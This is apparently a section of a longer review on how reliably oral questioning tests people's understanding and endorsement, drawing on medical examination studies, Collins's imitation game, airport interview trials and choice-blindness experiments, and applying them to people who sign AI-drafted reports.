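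The study probably overstates how consistent the examiners were. Their marks for the same case correlated at 0.91, but each pair discussed the candidate and could change their marks before recording them. If one examiner persuaded the other to give a low mark, the analysis would attribute the low marks to the case rather than to an examiner's error. The row for cases also combines the difficulty of the patients with gaps in candidates' knowledge, because the college had not consistently recorded which patients it used. Some patients were harder than others, which candidates described as a "lucky dip", and some candidates knew more about some illnesses than others. The college could correct for hard patients by adjusting the pass mark, but it can only deal with uneven knowledge by asking about more cases.

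### How far examiners agree

Trainee anaesthetists often take practice oral examinations. *Consistency, Inter-rater Reliability, and Validity of 441 Consecutive Mock Oral Examinations* covers five years of them at one institution, with 190 trainees. Examiners agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether a trainee should pass. Two examiners who decided by tossing a coin would agree 50 per cent of the time. The examiners therefore achieved 34 of the 50 percentage points of agreement possible above chance, or 0.68, which matches the published coefficient for agreement beyond chance.

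The American Board of Emergency Medicine's oral examination seems to have been much more reliable. In *Interexaminer agreement on the American Board of Emergency Medicine oral certification examination*, Bianchi, Gallagher and colleagues (2003) added a second trained examiner for 186 randomly chosen candidates, each of whom worked through six simulated cases. The second examiner only watched, and neither examiner saw the other's marks. The two agreed 97 per cent of the time on whether the candidate had performed critical actions acceptably, and 95 per cent on broader ratings of performance.

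These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Suppose examiners marked 95 per cent of critical actions as acceptable. Two examiners marking at random in that proportion would agree about 90 per cent of the time, so agreement of 97 per cent would be only about 0.68 of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement, the same as in the practice examinations. The 95 per cent is hypothetical, but most candidates for a final specialist examination probably do perform most critical actions acceptably.

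Jacobsohn, Klock and colleagues (2006), in *Poor inter-rater reliability on mock anesthesia oral examinations*, found far less agreement. They filmed 25 trainees taking a practice examination, then had six experienced examiners mark the recordings independently. Agreement beyond chance was 0.166. It was 0.275 when the trainees took another examination six weeks later, a difference that was not statistically significant.

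Marking separately may explain part of the gap between the two anaesthesia studies, since examiners who work together can pick up each other's standards or reactions. It can't explain all of the gap, because the emergency-medicine examiners also marked without seeing each other's scores. They judged many specific actions, however, which leaves less room for opinion than an overall verdict does. Jacobsohn and colleagues' graders also came from two national boards, although the researchers found no significant difference between the boards.

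It is less clear that examiners should confer. In *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments*, 12 examiners with an average of more than 13 years' experience marked the same three medical students, first alone and then in pairs. Their individual marks for the best student spanned 30 points. The marks that pairs agreed on spanned 24 points, while averaging each pair's separate marks would have reduced the range to 21. For the middling student, discussion did better than averaging. The students' average marks were well separated, at 76, 46 and 29, so examiners would usually have put them in the right order, but the mark a student received depended heavily on who gave it.

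In each of these studies, the examiners judged the same performance. Two examiners in separate rooms would also choose different questions, so their results would probably differ more. *Inter examiner reliability of the clinical parts of MRCPsych part II examinations*, a paper on British psychiatrists' examinations, warns that examiners who can ask whatever they like may concentrate on their pet interests. It raises the same concern about PhD vivas and job interviews.

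### Good mornings and bad afternoons

In 1992, candidates for the Canadian specialist examination in internal medicine had one oral session in the morning and another in the afternoon. *Content specificity and oral certification examinations* (Turnbull, Danoff and Norman, 1996) compared the two. Examiners agreed acceptably well about the performance they had just heard, but the correlation between a candidate's morning and afternoon marks was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the skill, so a candidate who did well in one session could easily do poorly in the other.

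The researchers attributed this to content specificity. Tiredness may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain so much, since it would have to affect some candidates far more than others. The whole examination's reliability was between 0.57 and 0.69. It was lower still when Turnbull and colleagues reduced the marks to pass, borderline or fail, because candidates with nearly identical marks end up in different categories if they fall on either side of a boundary.

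Davis and Karunathilake, in *The place of the oral examination in today’s assessment systems*, report figures from Swanson (1987) that vary the examiners as well as the cases. In these examinations, candidates role-played their way through clinical cases:

| Cases | Examiners | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, who saw all four cases | 0.45 |
| 4 | 4, one for each case | 0.69 |
| 8 | 8, one for each case | 0.82 |

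The first two rows involve the same number of cases and probably the same amount of questioning. The single examiner's marks are less reliable because an examiner who is harsh, or who comes to dislike a candidate in the first five minutes, affects all four marks. With four examiners, these errors partly cancel out.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much error came from each source. If the variance in candidates' true ability is 1, a reliability of 0.69 with four cases and four examiners implies an error variance of about 1.80 per case. The drop to 0.45 with a single examiner for all four cases implies that about 1.03 of this comes from the examiner and 0.77 from the case. This assumes that the examiner's error is the same in every case, so adding cases doesn't reduce it.

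On this estimate, a single examiner who asked about an unlimited number of cases would only reach a reliability of about 0.49. The Hot Cases have the opposite problem, because examiners can learn little from a single case. Conferring may have hidden some of the examiners' errors there, and the two examinations were very different, so the balance of error between examiners and cases may differ elsewhere. But a college that has not measured its own examination would be unwise to assume that either source of error is small.

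### How much questioning it takes

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a longer examination from that of a shorter one. If an examination has reliability ρ, one that is k times as long should have a reliability of:

kρ / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Doubling Swanson's four cases with four examiners gives a reliability of (2 × 0.69) / (1 + 0.69) = 1.38 / 1.69, or about 0.82, which is what Swanson reported for eight cases with eight examiners. The formula assumes the extra questioning is of the same kind as the original. It doesn't apply to a single examiner who asks more questions, because that examiner's own error doesn't average out.

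The Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how much reliability rises when the number of measurements doubles, is only a guide for real examinations. For the Canadian examination, applying it to correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 gives 0.46 to 0.64, a little lower than the published 0.57 to 0.69.

Rearranging the formula gives the amount of questioning needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1−ρ) / (ρ(1−R))

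*Oral Exams* (Bax, 2014) reproduces van der Vleuten and Schuwirth's reliability figures for examinations of different lengths. One hour of oral examination had a reliability of 0.50. Reaching 0.80 would take (0.80 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.20) = 4 hours. The table compares the formula's predictions with the published figures. Its last column converts the predictions into the share of candidates who would get the same result from a second examination, assuming that marks follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass.

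| Length of questioning | Predicted reliability | Published reliability | Same result twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.14 | | 55% |
| 20 minutes | 0.25 | | 58% |
| 1 hour | 0.50 (starting point) | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 0.67 | 0.69 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 0.80 | 0.82 | 80% |
| 9 hours | 0.90 | | 86% |

The predictions are close, but this supports the formula less than the match suggests. The published figures for two and four hours are identical to Swanson's for four and eight cases, so both sets may well come from the same examinations.

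Most oral examinations are unreliable largely because they are short, rather than because candidates answer aloud. Bax's table also covers the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which medical students move between short practical tasks with a standard marking scheme. Its reliability was 0.54 after one hour, 0.69 after two and 0.82 after four, almost the same as for oral examinations. Multiple-choice tests reached 0.62 in an hour, probably because a candidate can answer dozens of questions in that time.

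According to Davis and Karunathilake, Wass and colleagues (2003) estimated the reliability of pass-or-fail decisions in the structured oral examination for British family doctors at 0.7 after a single 20-minute oral, and 0.9 after four such orals with different examiners. The first figure is far higher than the 0.25 that the table suggests for 20 minutes. The two figures are consistent with each other, since the formula gives 0.90 for four orals if a single oral has a reliability of 0.7.

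The difference may come partly from what the coefficient measures. If most candidates are far above the pass mark, even imprecise marks will classify nearly all of them correctly, but the result for a candidate close to the pass mark will still be largely a matter of chance. The examination's structure may also have helped.

### What structure adds

In a structured oral examination, examiners use set questions or cases and written marking criteria. The evidence that this structure improves reliability is consistent, although much of it comes from small studies.

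*Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) reviewed 24 studies from medicine and dentistry. In one of them, by Madhukumar and colleagues, the structured viva had a reliability coefficient of 0.80 and the traditional viva 0.50. In another, reliability was 0.7 to 0.8 when anatomy examiners used a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 in an unstructured viva. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a university would have to question students for four times as long to raise reliability from 0.50 to 0.80, so a written marking scheme seems an easier way to get the same improvement. However, Abuzied and Nabag could not combine the results into an overall estimate because too few studies had calculated reliability.

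Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, searched more widely and found 102 studies. The median coefficient for structured examinations was 0.75. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, and standardisation or training raised it from 0.49 to 0.82. An examination needed roughly six to ten cases or examiners to reach 0.80. Only 15 studies reported agreement between examiners, about half had small samples, and more than 90 per cent had limited generalizability, often because they covered a single institution.

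Many of these coefficients are values of Cronbach's alpha, which is high when candidates who do well on one part of an examination also do well on the others. A high alpha doesn't mean that another examiner would give the same result. If an examiner likes a candidate's opening answer and marks the next four generously, all five marks will agree, which raises alpha. But another examiner might have disliked the opening answer and marked all five down. A good marking scheme should reduce this problem, but alpha can't show whether it has. The practice examinations for anaesthetists had an internal consistency of 0.82, but Swanson's 0.82 is a much greater achievement because it describes agreement across eight cases and eight examiners.

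If everyone answers the same questions, nobody fails because they drew the hard ones, a problem that marking criteria don't address. Amiel and colleagues reached a reliability of 0.64 with Israeli medical students by using five standard questions in each oral, and Anastakis and colleagues reached 0.75 with Canadian trainee surgeons by specifying the answers and the marks for each. But five questions can't cover a whole subject, so a candidate who happens to know those five topics well will still score higher than they deserve.

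In *Comparison of Structured and Conventional Viva Voce in Pharmacology Teaching*, medical students scored higher in a structured viva and liked its organisation, but some said it gave them too little time and too little opportunity to go into depth. An examiner who must get through a fixed list of questions has less freedom to follow up on a suspicious answer.

Examiners don't always use this freedom well. Davis and Karunathilake describe three studies, published between 1966 and 1985, in which researchers classified the questions examiners asked in medical orals. Examiners mostly asked for facts. In one of the studies, Christine McGuire found that specialist examinations in the United States measured how fast candidates could recall isolated facts under stress. A college that wrote better questions in advance might therefore lose some spontaneity but still learn more about candidates' reasoning.

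A sensible compromise between fully scripted and fully free questioning would be to fix the opening questions and the marking criteria, and let examiners ask follow-up questions for a set time. No published study seems to have compared this directly with the other two formats on the same people.

### Ten questions or fifty

Evidence from outside medicine is more limited, but it suggests schools have similar problems. In *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating*, Brownlie describes a study of oral examinations in Norwegian secondary schools. Students' opening presentations lasted 5 to 16 minutes, and the discussions that followed lasted 7 to 23 minutes. In a follow-up study, the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50.

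If 50 questions gave a reliability of 0.80, ten of the same kind would give about 0.44. Two students could receive the same grade based on very different amounts of evidence. An examiner who has heard several excellent answers may reasonably stop early and spend the time on a borderline student. But if an examiner stops early because of a mistaken first impression, nobody will discover the mistake.

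Norwegian students also received different kinds of help. In *Managing students’ insufficient answers in oral examinations*, Vonen, Solem and Skovholt (2022) found that when a student could not answer properly, some teachers reworded the question and supplied more information, while others moved on to something else. Examiners who asked several questions in one turn also gave students a framework for the answer, according to *Asking more than one question in one turn in oral examinations* (2021). For example, a student who is asked "Why did the war start? Was it mainly about trade?" learns that trade is worth mentioning.

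These studies analyzed conversations closely but did not calculate reliability, so they can't show how many grades would have changed. They do show that a second examiner who marks a recording may miss an important source of error. Both examiners might agree that a student answered well without noticing that the teacher had supplied half the answer.

### Questioning one person about one document

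A medical college examines a doctor to predict how they will treat thousands of future patients, so any variation in the doctor's performance from case to case is error. A hospital that questions its facilities manager about the refrigerator report only wants to know whether the manager understands that report. If the report makes five claims and the questioner asks about all five, there is hardly any sampling error. But a few questions about a 300-page safety assessment would leave most of it untested, and a manager who understands chapter 2 may not understand chapter 9.

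The coefficients may also be higher for signers than for doctors. Reliability depends on both how much candidates differ in ability and how much error examiners make. Everyone who takes a Hot Case has already passed a written examination, which removes the weakest candidates. Signers might range from people who did all the analysis themselves to people who never opened the file. Examiners can tell apart a signer who knows nothing and one who knows everything much more easily than two signers who each understand about half. If the variance in candidates' ability had been four times as large in the Hot Cases, with the same amount of error, the reliability would have been 0.74 instead of 0.42.

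The reliability of 0.14 that the formula predicts for ten minutes of medical questioning is therefore probably too low for questioning about a short report. The size of the underestimate is unknown, because the medical studies include no comparable check on a single document.

Keeping the subject narrow does not reduce the questioner's own error. Brownlie suggests a five-minute conversation in which a student explains why they included a particular reference, describes one notable revision and says how AI influenced their thinking. One teacher would normally hold this conversation, choose the reference and judge the answers. The estimate from Swanson's figures puts reliability at about 0.49 with a single examiner, even if the number of questions is unlimited. That estimate comes from doctors' orals with unknown marking rules, and a teacher with clear criteria might do better. But Torab-Miandoab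 and colleagues attribute 84.1 per cent of the variance in scores to examiners' severity, compared with 3.5 per cent in the Hot Cases, so a teacher without clear criteria might do considerably worse.

Splitting the questioning time between two people would make the check more reliable than giving it all to one. By the same estimate, reliability is 0.41 when one examiner asks about two cases and 0.53 when two examiners each ask about one. For a document, two colleagues could each question the signer for five minutes about different sections and write down their verdicts before discussing them. If only one person is available to ask questions, a colleague could mark a recording later, although this would not correct for badly chosen questions.

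Most organisations can't provide two questioners for everyone. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving additional cases only to candidates with borderline results, and the same approach could work for signers who fail a first interview. In the earlier example of 1,000 signers, 80 of the 100 who lacked understanding failed the check, as did 90 of the 900 who had it. If a different questioner then interviews those 170 people with different questions, and the two interviews' errors are independent, 73 people fail twice, only 9 of whom understand their work. But 36 of the 100 signers without understanding now pass, up from 20.

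The second interview helps this much only if the errors in the first came from its questioner or its questions. Someone who failed the first because of nerves or an unfamiliar language will probably have the same difficulty in the second, so two questioners may agree about a signer and both be wrong.

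## Confident speakers, biased examiners and impostors who pass

Reliability studies measure whether examiners agree, so two examiners who both mistake a calm voice for understanding still count as reliable. To find out whether examiners are marking knowledge or delivery, researchers have to vary one and hold the other fixed.

### The same answers, delivered differently

Rowland-Morin and colleagues (1991) and Burchard and colleagues (1995) had actors memorise transcripts of surgery students' oral examinations and deliver them with different verbal styles and in different clothes. The same words should have earned the same marks, but Davis and Karunathilake report that verbal style and dress both influenced the scores.

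The influence was probably modest. *Comparative Evaluation of Educational Methods in Surgical Resident Education*, by two of the same researchers (Rowland-Morin and Coe, 1995), cites a later, much more comprehensive study of theirs, which found that the content of an answer was "paramount" and communication skills a lesser factor. A polished speaker who knows no surgery should therefore still fail. Manner matters most for candidates close to the pass mark, where half a point either way decides the result.

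*The effect of improving communication competency on the certifying examination* (Rowland-Morin, Coe and colleagues, 2002) describes a course for surgeons facing the American Board of Surgery's oral examination. The course identifies gaps in their knowledge but teaches only verbal and nonverbal behaviour. It was successful enough to keep running for two decades, according to *The certifying examination of the american board of surgery* (Rowland, Trus and colleagues, 2012). The course's success is weak evidence that delivery decides results, because surgeons who learn which topics they are weak on can study them.

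Thomas and colleagues (1992) filmed 40 medical students in New Zealand during an oral examination in psychiatry. Six experienced examiners marked each student from a transcript and later from the video. According to Bax's summary, what students said did not mainly determine their marks, and confident students scored higher. Among men, anxious students scored lower. But students who know the answers have good reason to be confident, so examiners may not have been rewarding confidence for its own sake. The examiners also agreed poorly with each other, and marks that contain a lot of error can't depend strongly on anything, including what students said.

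The same difficulty affects larger studies. *Clinical communication skills compared with written and oral examination performance* followed 403 pharmacy students and found that their oral marks correlated 0.49 with ratings of their communication but only 0.19 with their marks in a written examination. The communication ratings came from the same oral examination, and they rewarded students for being well prepared and for giving concise recommendations, which is easier for someone who knows the subject. The correlations therefore don't show that the oral measured communication more than knowledge.

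Examiners may also be unable to judge what candidates know separately from how well they communicate. In *Judges' perception of candidates' organization and communication*, Houston and Myford analysed the marks that 99 judges gave 684 doctors in a specialist oral examination. They used the ratings of each doctor's clinical competence to predict whether a judge would find the doctor's organisation and communication acceptable. These predictions were right 80 per cent of the time, but the paper's figures imply that always guessing "unacceptable" would have been right roughly 69 per cent of the time. Houston and Myford suspect a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every separate rating. If they are right, adding a separate box for communication to the marking sheet won't stop a candidate's manner from affecting the mark for knowledge.

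### Ethnicity and training abroad

Doctors who failed the examination for membership of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, and some of their colleagues, suggested that racial discrimination was to blame. *Oral examinations* (Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues, 2000) describes a 1995 study in which Asian doctors trained abroad did less well than other groups, while the success rate of British Asians was not in question. Doctors trained abroad failed the written paper more often, and only those who passed it took the oral. Among those who took the oral, ethnic minority doctors trained abroad still did worse than others.

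The gap is suspicious because everyone at the oral had already shown some knowledge by passing a written paper. But it isn't conclusive, because one group may have passed the paper only narrowly, and such a group would probably do worse in any later examination.

Roberts and colleagues therefore studied the conversations themselves, looking for ways a candidate's style of talking and presenting themselves could lead to a poor mark. They used discourse analysis, which examines details such as sentence structure, intonation and who speaks when. According to Davis and Karunathilake's summary, they concluded that candidates from ethnic minorities and those trained abroad may face hidden difficulties that lead to discrimination. This can happen even when the examiner is not hostile. If the examiner expects a doctor to state an opinion first and then defend it, a candidate who has learned to lay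 out the considerations first may seem evasive.

The college's later clinical skills assessment, in which candidates hold simulated consultations, allowed a more direct test of whether examiners favour people like themselves. A study of 52,000 marked cases and 251 examiners found no consistent evidence that they do, according to Pulse's *MRCGP examiners ‘do not favour their own’, claims study*. Examiners gave slightly lower marks to candidates of the opposite ethnicity, but this explained only 0.06 per cent of the variation in scores. Examiners who had trained abroad marked all candidates harder, including those who had also trained abroad.

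This is strong evidence against favouritism, at least in that examination, but it can't rule out a bias that all examiners share. If examiners of every background took two marks off for an unfamiliar accent, comparing white and ethnic minority examiners would not reveal it. *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021* reports that a 2014 judicial review and a later literature review found no evidence of racial discrimination, although some commentators continued to blame unconscious bias. To detect a shared bias, researchers would need something like the actor experiments, with the same answers given in different accents.

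### Nerves, second languages and disability

Brownlie describes a German study in which university students felt more anxious in oral examinations than in written ones. Davis and Karunathilake, writing about medicine in 2005, found no evidence that orals were more stressful than other examinations. They mention a doctor who found examining a patient in front of assessors worse than an oral.

Anxious people don't necessarily get lower marks, and when they do, anxiety may not be the cause. Some people are anxious because they haven't prepared. To show that nerves hide knowledge, researchers need to measure it separately, then check whether anxious people do worse aloud than equally knowledgeable calm people. The New Zealand study linked anxiety with lower marks in men but could not establish whether nerves hid their knowledge or they were anxious because they knew less.

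Brownlie worries that people working in a second language may understand a subject well but need more time to express it. Disability can cause similar problems. An examiner may mistake a stammer for uncertainty about the facts, and someone with impaired hearing may mishear a question and give a sensible answer to a different one.

Brownlie recommends telling students in advance about the examination's purpose, marking criteria and types of question. Brownlie also recommends regular practice, time to think before answering, and adjustments such as letting students choose when to take the examination and whether to stand or sit. These suggestions are sensible, but Brownlie doesn't report a trial of them.

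An accommodation makes a check more valid if it helps people who understand their work more than it helps people who don't. Thirty seconds of silence gives a bilingual engineer time to find the English word for a valve, but is little use to someone who never read the report. Seeing the exact questions the evening before would help both of them. Researchers could measure the difference by first testing a group's understanding in some other way, then giving a random half of the group extra thinking time during the check.

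Typing removes several problems, since the examiner can't hear an accent or a stammer. But typed examinations, like the one at Bar-Ilan University, need supervision to prevent outside help.

### The lecturer who knew nothing

Speakers with no expertise can also make a good impression. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired an actor to lecture on game theory and the education of doctors, introducing him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They gave him a popular science article to work from and coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to answer questions in the same way. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators heard him live, and 44 other people watched a recording. Their answers to a questionnaire about the lecture were mostly favourable.

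The experiment doesn't show that experts can't recognise nonsense, although it is often taken to. The listeners were not experts in game theory, and they were rating a lecture, with no reason to test the lecturer. They also heard no sound lecture for comparison, and they might have liked one much more. Only the eleven people in the room could have asked him anything.

It does show that a question-and-answer session does not automatically check understanding. The actor took questions and nobody exposed him. A questioner who accepts vague answers learns little more than someone watching the recording.

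### The sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has also passed for an expert, but in a very different way. He first interviewed physicists searching for gravitational waves in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. He writes in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) that he could talk physics with them over lunch, but could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

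In Collins's first test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one of them. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. One asked how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change if its laser were ten times as powerful. This time he added more people for comparison, including astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. Markers gave each answer one to four points, so the highest possible total was 32. The table shows the average totals.

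| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by physicists in unrelated fields | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 20 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their colleagues and far above scientists who worked down the corridor. The social scientists in the last column could hardly tell anyone apart. Even physicists marked poorly outside their own field. Of the two in the middle column, one gave the specialists clearly higher marks and the other marked almost at random. A hospital whose lawyer questions an engineer about a generator should expect the lawyer to judge about as poorly as the social scientists did.

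Both tests were small and used fixed written questions without follow-ups. But Collins's ability extended beyond written answers. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of a heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. Barish argued that a small prototype already measured movements almost as tiny as the full-sized detector would need to, and that the detector's greater length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins himself supplied the lengths, 40 metres for the prototype and 4,000 for the detector.

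### Talking about a field and working in it

Collins and Evans call what Collins had "interactional expertise", a command of a field's language acquired through long conversation with its practitioners. They call the ability to do the work "contributory expertise". They claim that someone with only interactional expertise can understand a practice well enough to make sound technical judgements about it, though talk alone can't teach anyone to do it. Collins points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position.

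Collins and Evans also propose a bolder conjecture, that in a test involving only language, the best interactional experts would be indistinguishable from people who do the work. They did not really believe this, so they looked for cases where it would fail. Blind people live among sighted people and hear them talk all day, so Collins and Evans had blind people pretend to be sighted while sighted judges questioned them. The blind participants did much better than sighted people who pretended to be blind. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the conjecture remains hard to prove, because researchers would have to show that the people who passed had learned only from talk.

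*Nature* reported Collins's first test under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects that it was not a hoax and that he understood the physics. Whether he is right depends on what the judges were checking. If they wanted to know who could build a detector, two of them were wrong and seven were no help. But Collins did understand the physics by the definition used for signers, so he deserved to pass if the judges were checking whether he could explain it and say what would change with a stronger laser.

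The actor who played Dr Fox needed some coaching, but Collins needed years among physicists, and a person who spends years learning to answer a field's questions learns a good deal about the field. Likewise, a signer who never ran the analysis may understand it well enough to defend it. An employer who also needs someone able to redo the analysis should test that by handing over new data and asking for the result, because a conversation won't show it.

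This kind of understanding goes out of date. In 2015, Collins was asked why a proposed detector should go underground. He answered mainly that wind changes the density of the air, and he thought the physicists' answers were wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that tiny ripples in the Earth's surface were the serious problem. Similarly, a signer who passes the check may give outdated answers a few years later.

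Questions about physics also didn't test whether Collins still knew whose work specialists took seriously, and he considered losing that knowledge a greater loss. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, published a paper claiming new evidence for gravitational waves. Collins asked around and found that only he had read it, because physicists no longer trusted Weber's results. An outsider could have understood every line without knowing that specialists ignored it. By 2015, Collins knew only about 20 of the 45 people whose emails he had saved from two important days, and could no longer judge how seriously to take many of them. A signer may have the same problem with a study that an AI system cites. A questioner can test for it by asking why the signer trusts the study and whether other researchers do.

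### Checking what a person ought to know

People are bad at spotting a bluff from signs such as nervousness. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* (Parkhouse and Ormerod, 2018) cites a review of 206 studies in which more than 20,000 people judged whether somebody was lying. These people were right 54 per cent of the time, and training and experience made little difference. Demeanour should be even less useful with signers, because many who don't understand their work believe they do and so aren't lying.

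Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tried questioning passengers about what they claimed to know. A security agent first chats with the passenger to see how they normally behave, then asks open questions that commit them to an account, and finally tests the account with a question they didn't expect but should be able to answer. For example, the agent might ask someone who claims to have studied at Oxford how to get from the railway station to the university by public transport. After up to three rounds, the agent decides whether to let the passenger through.

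In the trial Bower describes in *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*, researchers randomly assigned 79 of 162 agents at major European airports to two weeks of training in the new method. The others kept to scripted questions and looked for suspicious behaviour. Over eight months, 204 paid volunteers tried to get through with false stories, which they had a week to research and rehearse. Their payment doubled if they succeeded. There was one for every 1,000 real passengers, and the agents did not know who the volunteers were.

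Agents using the new method caught 66 per cent of the lying volunteers, even though the volunteers had rehearsed. Agents using the old method caught about 5 per cent, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Both groups flagged less than 1 per cent of real passengers. In *A new way to spot danger at airports*, Dando (2014) attributes the new method's success to unpredictable questions, which prevented deceivers from sticking to a script.

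Even so, most of the people flagged would have been honest. Among 100,000 passengers including 100 impostors, agents who flagged half of 1 per cent of the real passengers would have stopped about 500 honest people and 66 impostors. Only 12 per cent of the people they stopped would have been impostors. An airport can follow up a flag by searching a bag, which is a small inconvenience to an honest passenger.

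The new method got passengers to say more with fewer questions. *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement* (Dando and Ormerod, 2020) compared recordings of 120 real passengers. Agents using the new method asked about 10 questions each, compared with 27 under the old one, but passengers said about 203 words instead of 26. Interviews lasted around three minutes with either method. Passengers also rated the new method as more enjoyable, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.1, so unexpected questions need not feel like an interrogation.

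There are several reasons for caution. Training changed the questions agents asked and may also have made the agents more attentive. The psychologist Mark Frank told Bower that volunteers who faced no danger of arrest may have shown fewer signs of deceit than real criminals would, which would make the old method look worse than it is. Ormerod and Dando also sell their method through a company.

A later experiment by Parkhouse and Ormerod was much less encouraging. They had 60 students collect boxes from a building across their campus, while another 60 only pretended to have done it. Ten trained interviewers each questioned 12 students. Some interviewers asked questions the students would have expected, and others asked about unexpected details, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door. Unexpected questions did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance.

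One plausible explanation is that these interviewers had to follow a fixed list, whereas the airport agents could choose a check to fit what the passenger had just told them, as Turing's interrogator did with the sonnet. If so, surprise alone isn't enough, and the questioner has to use the earlier answers. But the two studies differed in many other ways, including how long the interviewers trained.

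Signers who bluff are also harder to catch than false passengers in one respect, because they can prepare by studying a single report. Someone who pretends to have studied at Oxford must be ready for questions about a whole city. The best unexpected questions for a signer are about things that aren't in the report but that anyone who did the work would know. If the hospital's facilities manager says she inspected the generator before signing, the questioner can ask what stands next to it. If she says she considered flooding, the questioner can ask how high the generator sits above the floor.

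Unexpected questions carry a risk for honest signers. In *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, truthful people also found them considerably harder than expected ones. The manager may have inspected the generator carefully without noticing the boxes beside it. If a signer misses one detail, the examiner should therefore ask another question before reaching a verdict.

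Parkhouse and Ormerod found one clear benefit of unexpected questions. People who only read transcripts of the interviews judged more accurately when the interviews contained such questions, especially about place and time. Perhaps the interviewers themselves were too busy asking questions to weigh the answers. An organisation could have one person question the signer and another judge the transcript. The reader would not see the signer's clothes or hear a confident voice, although clumsy grammar would still show that the signer was using a second language.

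## Whether questioning can show endorsement

Someone who understands a report well enough to defend it may still disagree with it. The hospital's facilities manager might explain why the refrigerator report recommends against a second generator while thinking that the hospital should buy one. Or she might have had no opinion until somebody asked her to defend the recommendation, and then convinced herself as she answered. Endorsement requires considering and accepting the recommendation before signing, so in both cases she would pass a check on understanding without having endorsed it.

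### What would count as evidence

One sign that people endorse the work they sign is that they give their own reasons for accepting it. If the manager says she can accept a loss every 25 years because the supplier replaces spoiled vaccine within two days, she is giving a reason that isn't in the report. This is stronger evidence if the questioner can confirm that she called the supplier before signing. If she only repeats the report's reasons, she shows that she read it, but not necessarily that she agrees with it.

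A questioner can also check whether the manager was willing to change or reject parts of the work. If she would have signed whatever the AI system produced, her signature is no evidence that she agrees with this version. A record of what she struck out of the draft, and why, is better evidence than her saying she would have objected to anything wrong. An unedited draft proves little by itself, since it may have been right.

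Endorsement should also be fairly stable over time. If she accepts the recommendation on Monday and rejects it on Friday without having learned anything new, her acceptance was probably shallow. Stubborn people also stick to their answers, so a stable answer is better evidence of endorsement once she has heard the best case for the second generator.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of female faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in 3 of 15 trials they used a card trick to swap in the rejected one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 per cent of the switches at the time, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face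 had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 survey statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated statements of general principle. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them.

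By then, two of the three statements had been replaced by their opposites. The original statements were on a lightly glued slip, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when participants folded the page over, exposing the reversed statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had firmly agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have firmly agreed that they should. The experimenter also summarised each position aloud so that nobody would misread it.

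Participants corrected 44 per cent of the reversed principles and 50 per cent of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Participants caught more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31 per cent of those where they had given a rating of 1 or 9.

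Fifty-three per cent of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Three raters who did not know the original ratings read transcripts of the explanations and judged where each speaker stood on the nine-point scale. Their judgements correlated 0.71 with the false position for reversed answers and 0.59 with the real position for unaltered ones. Someone reading the transcripts would have had little chance of telling which explanations defended the speaker's original opinion.

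A fluent defence is therefore weak evidence of what the signer accepted beforehand. Suppose 60 of 100 signers endorsed their report before signing, and 95 per cent of those 60 defend it well. Suppose half of the other 40 also defend it well, roughly the rate at which people in the park accepted reversed statements. Then 77 signers give a good defence, and 57 of them had endorsed the report. A good defence therefore raises the probability of prior endorsement only from 60 to 74 per cent.

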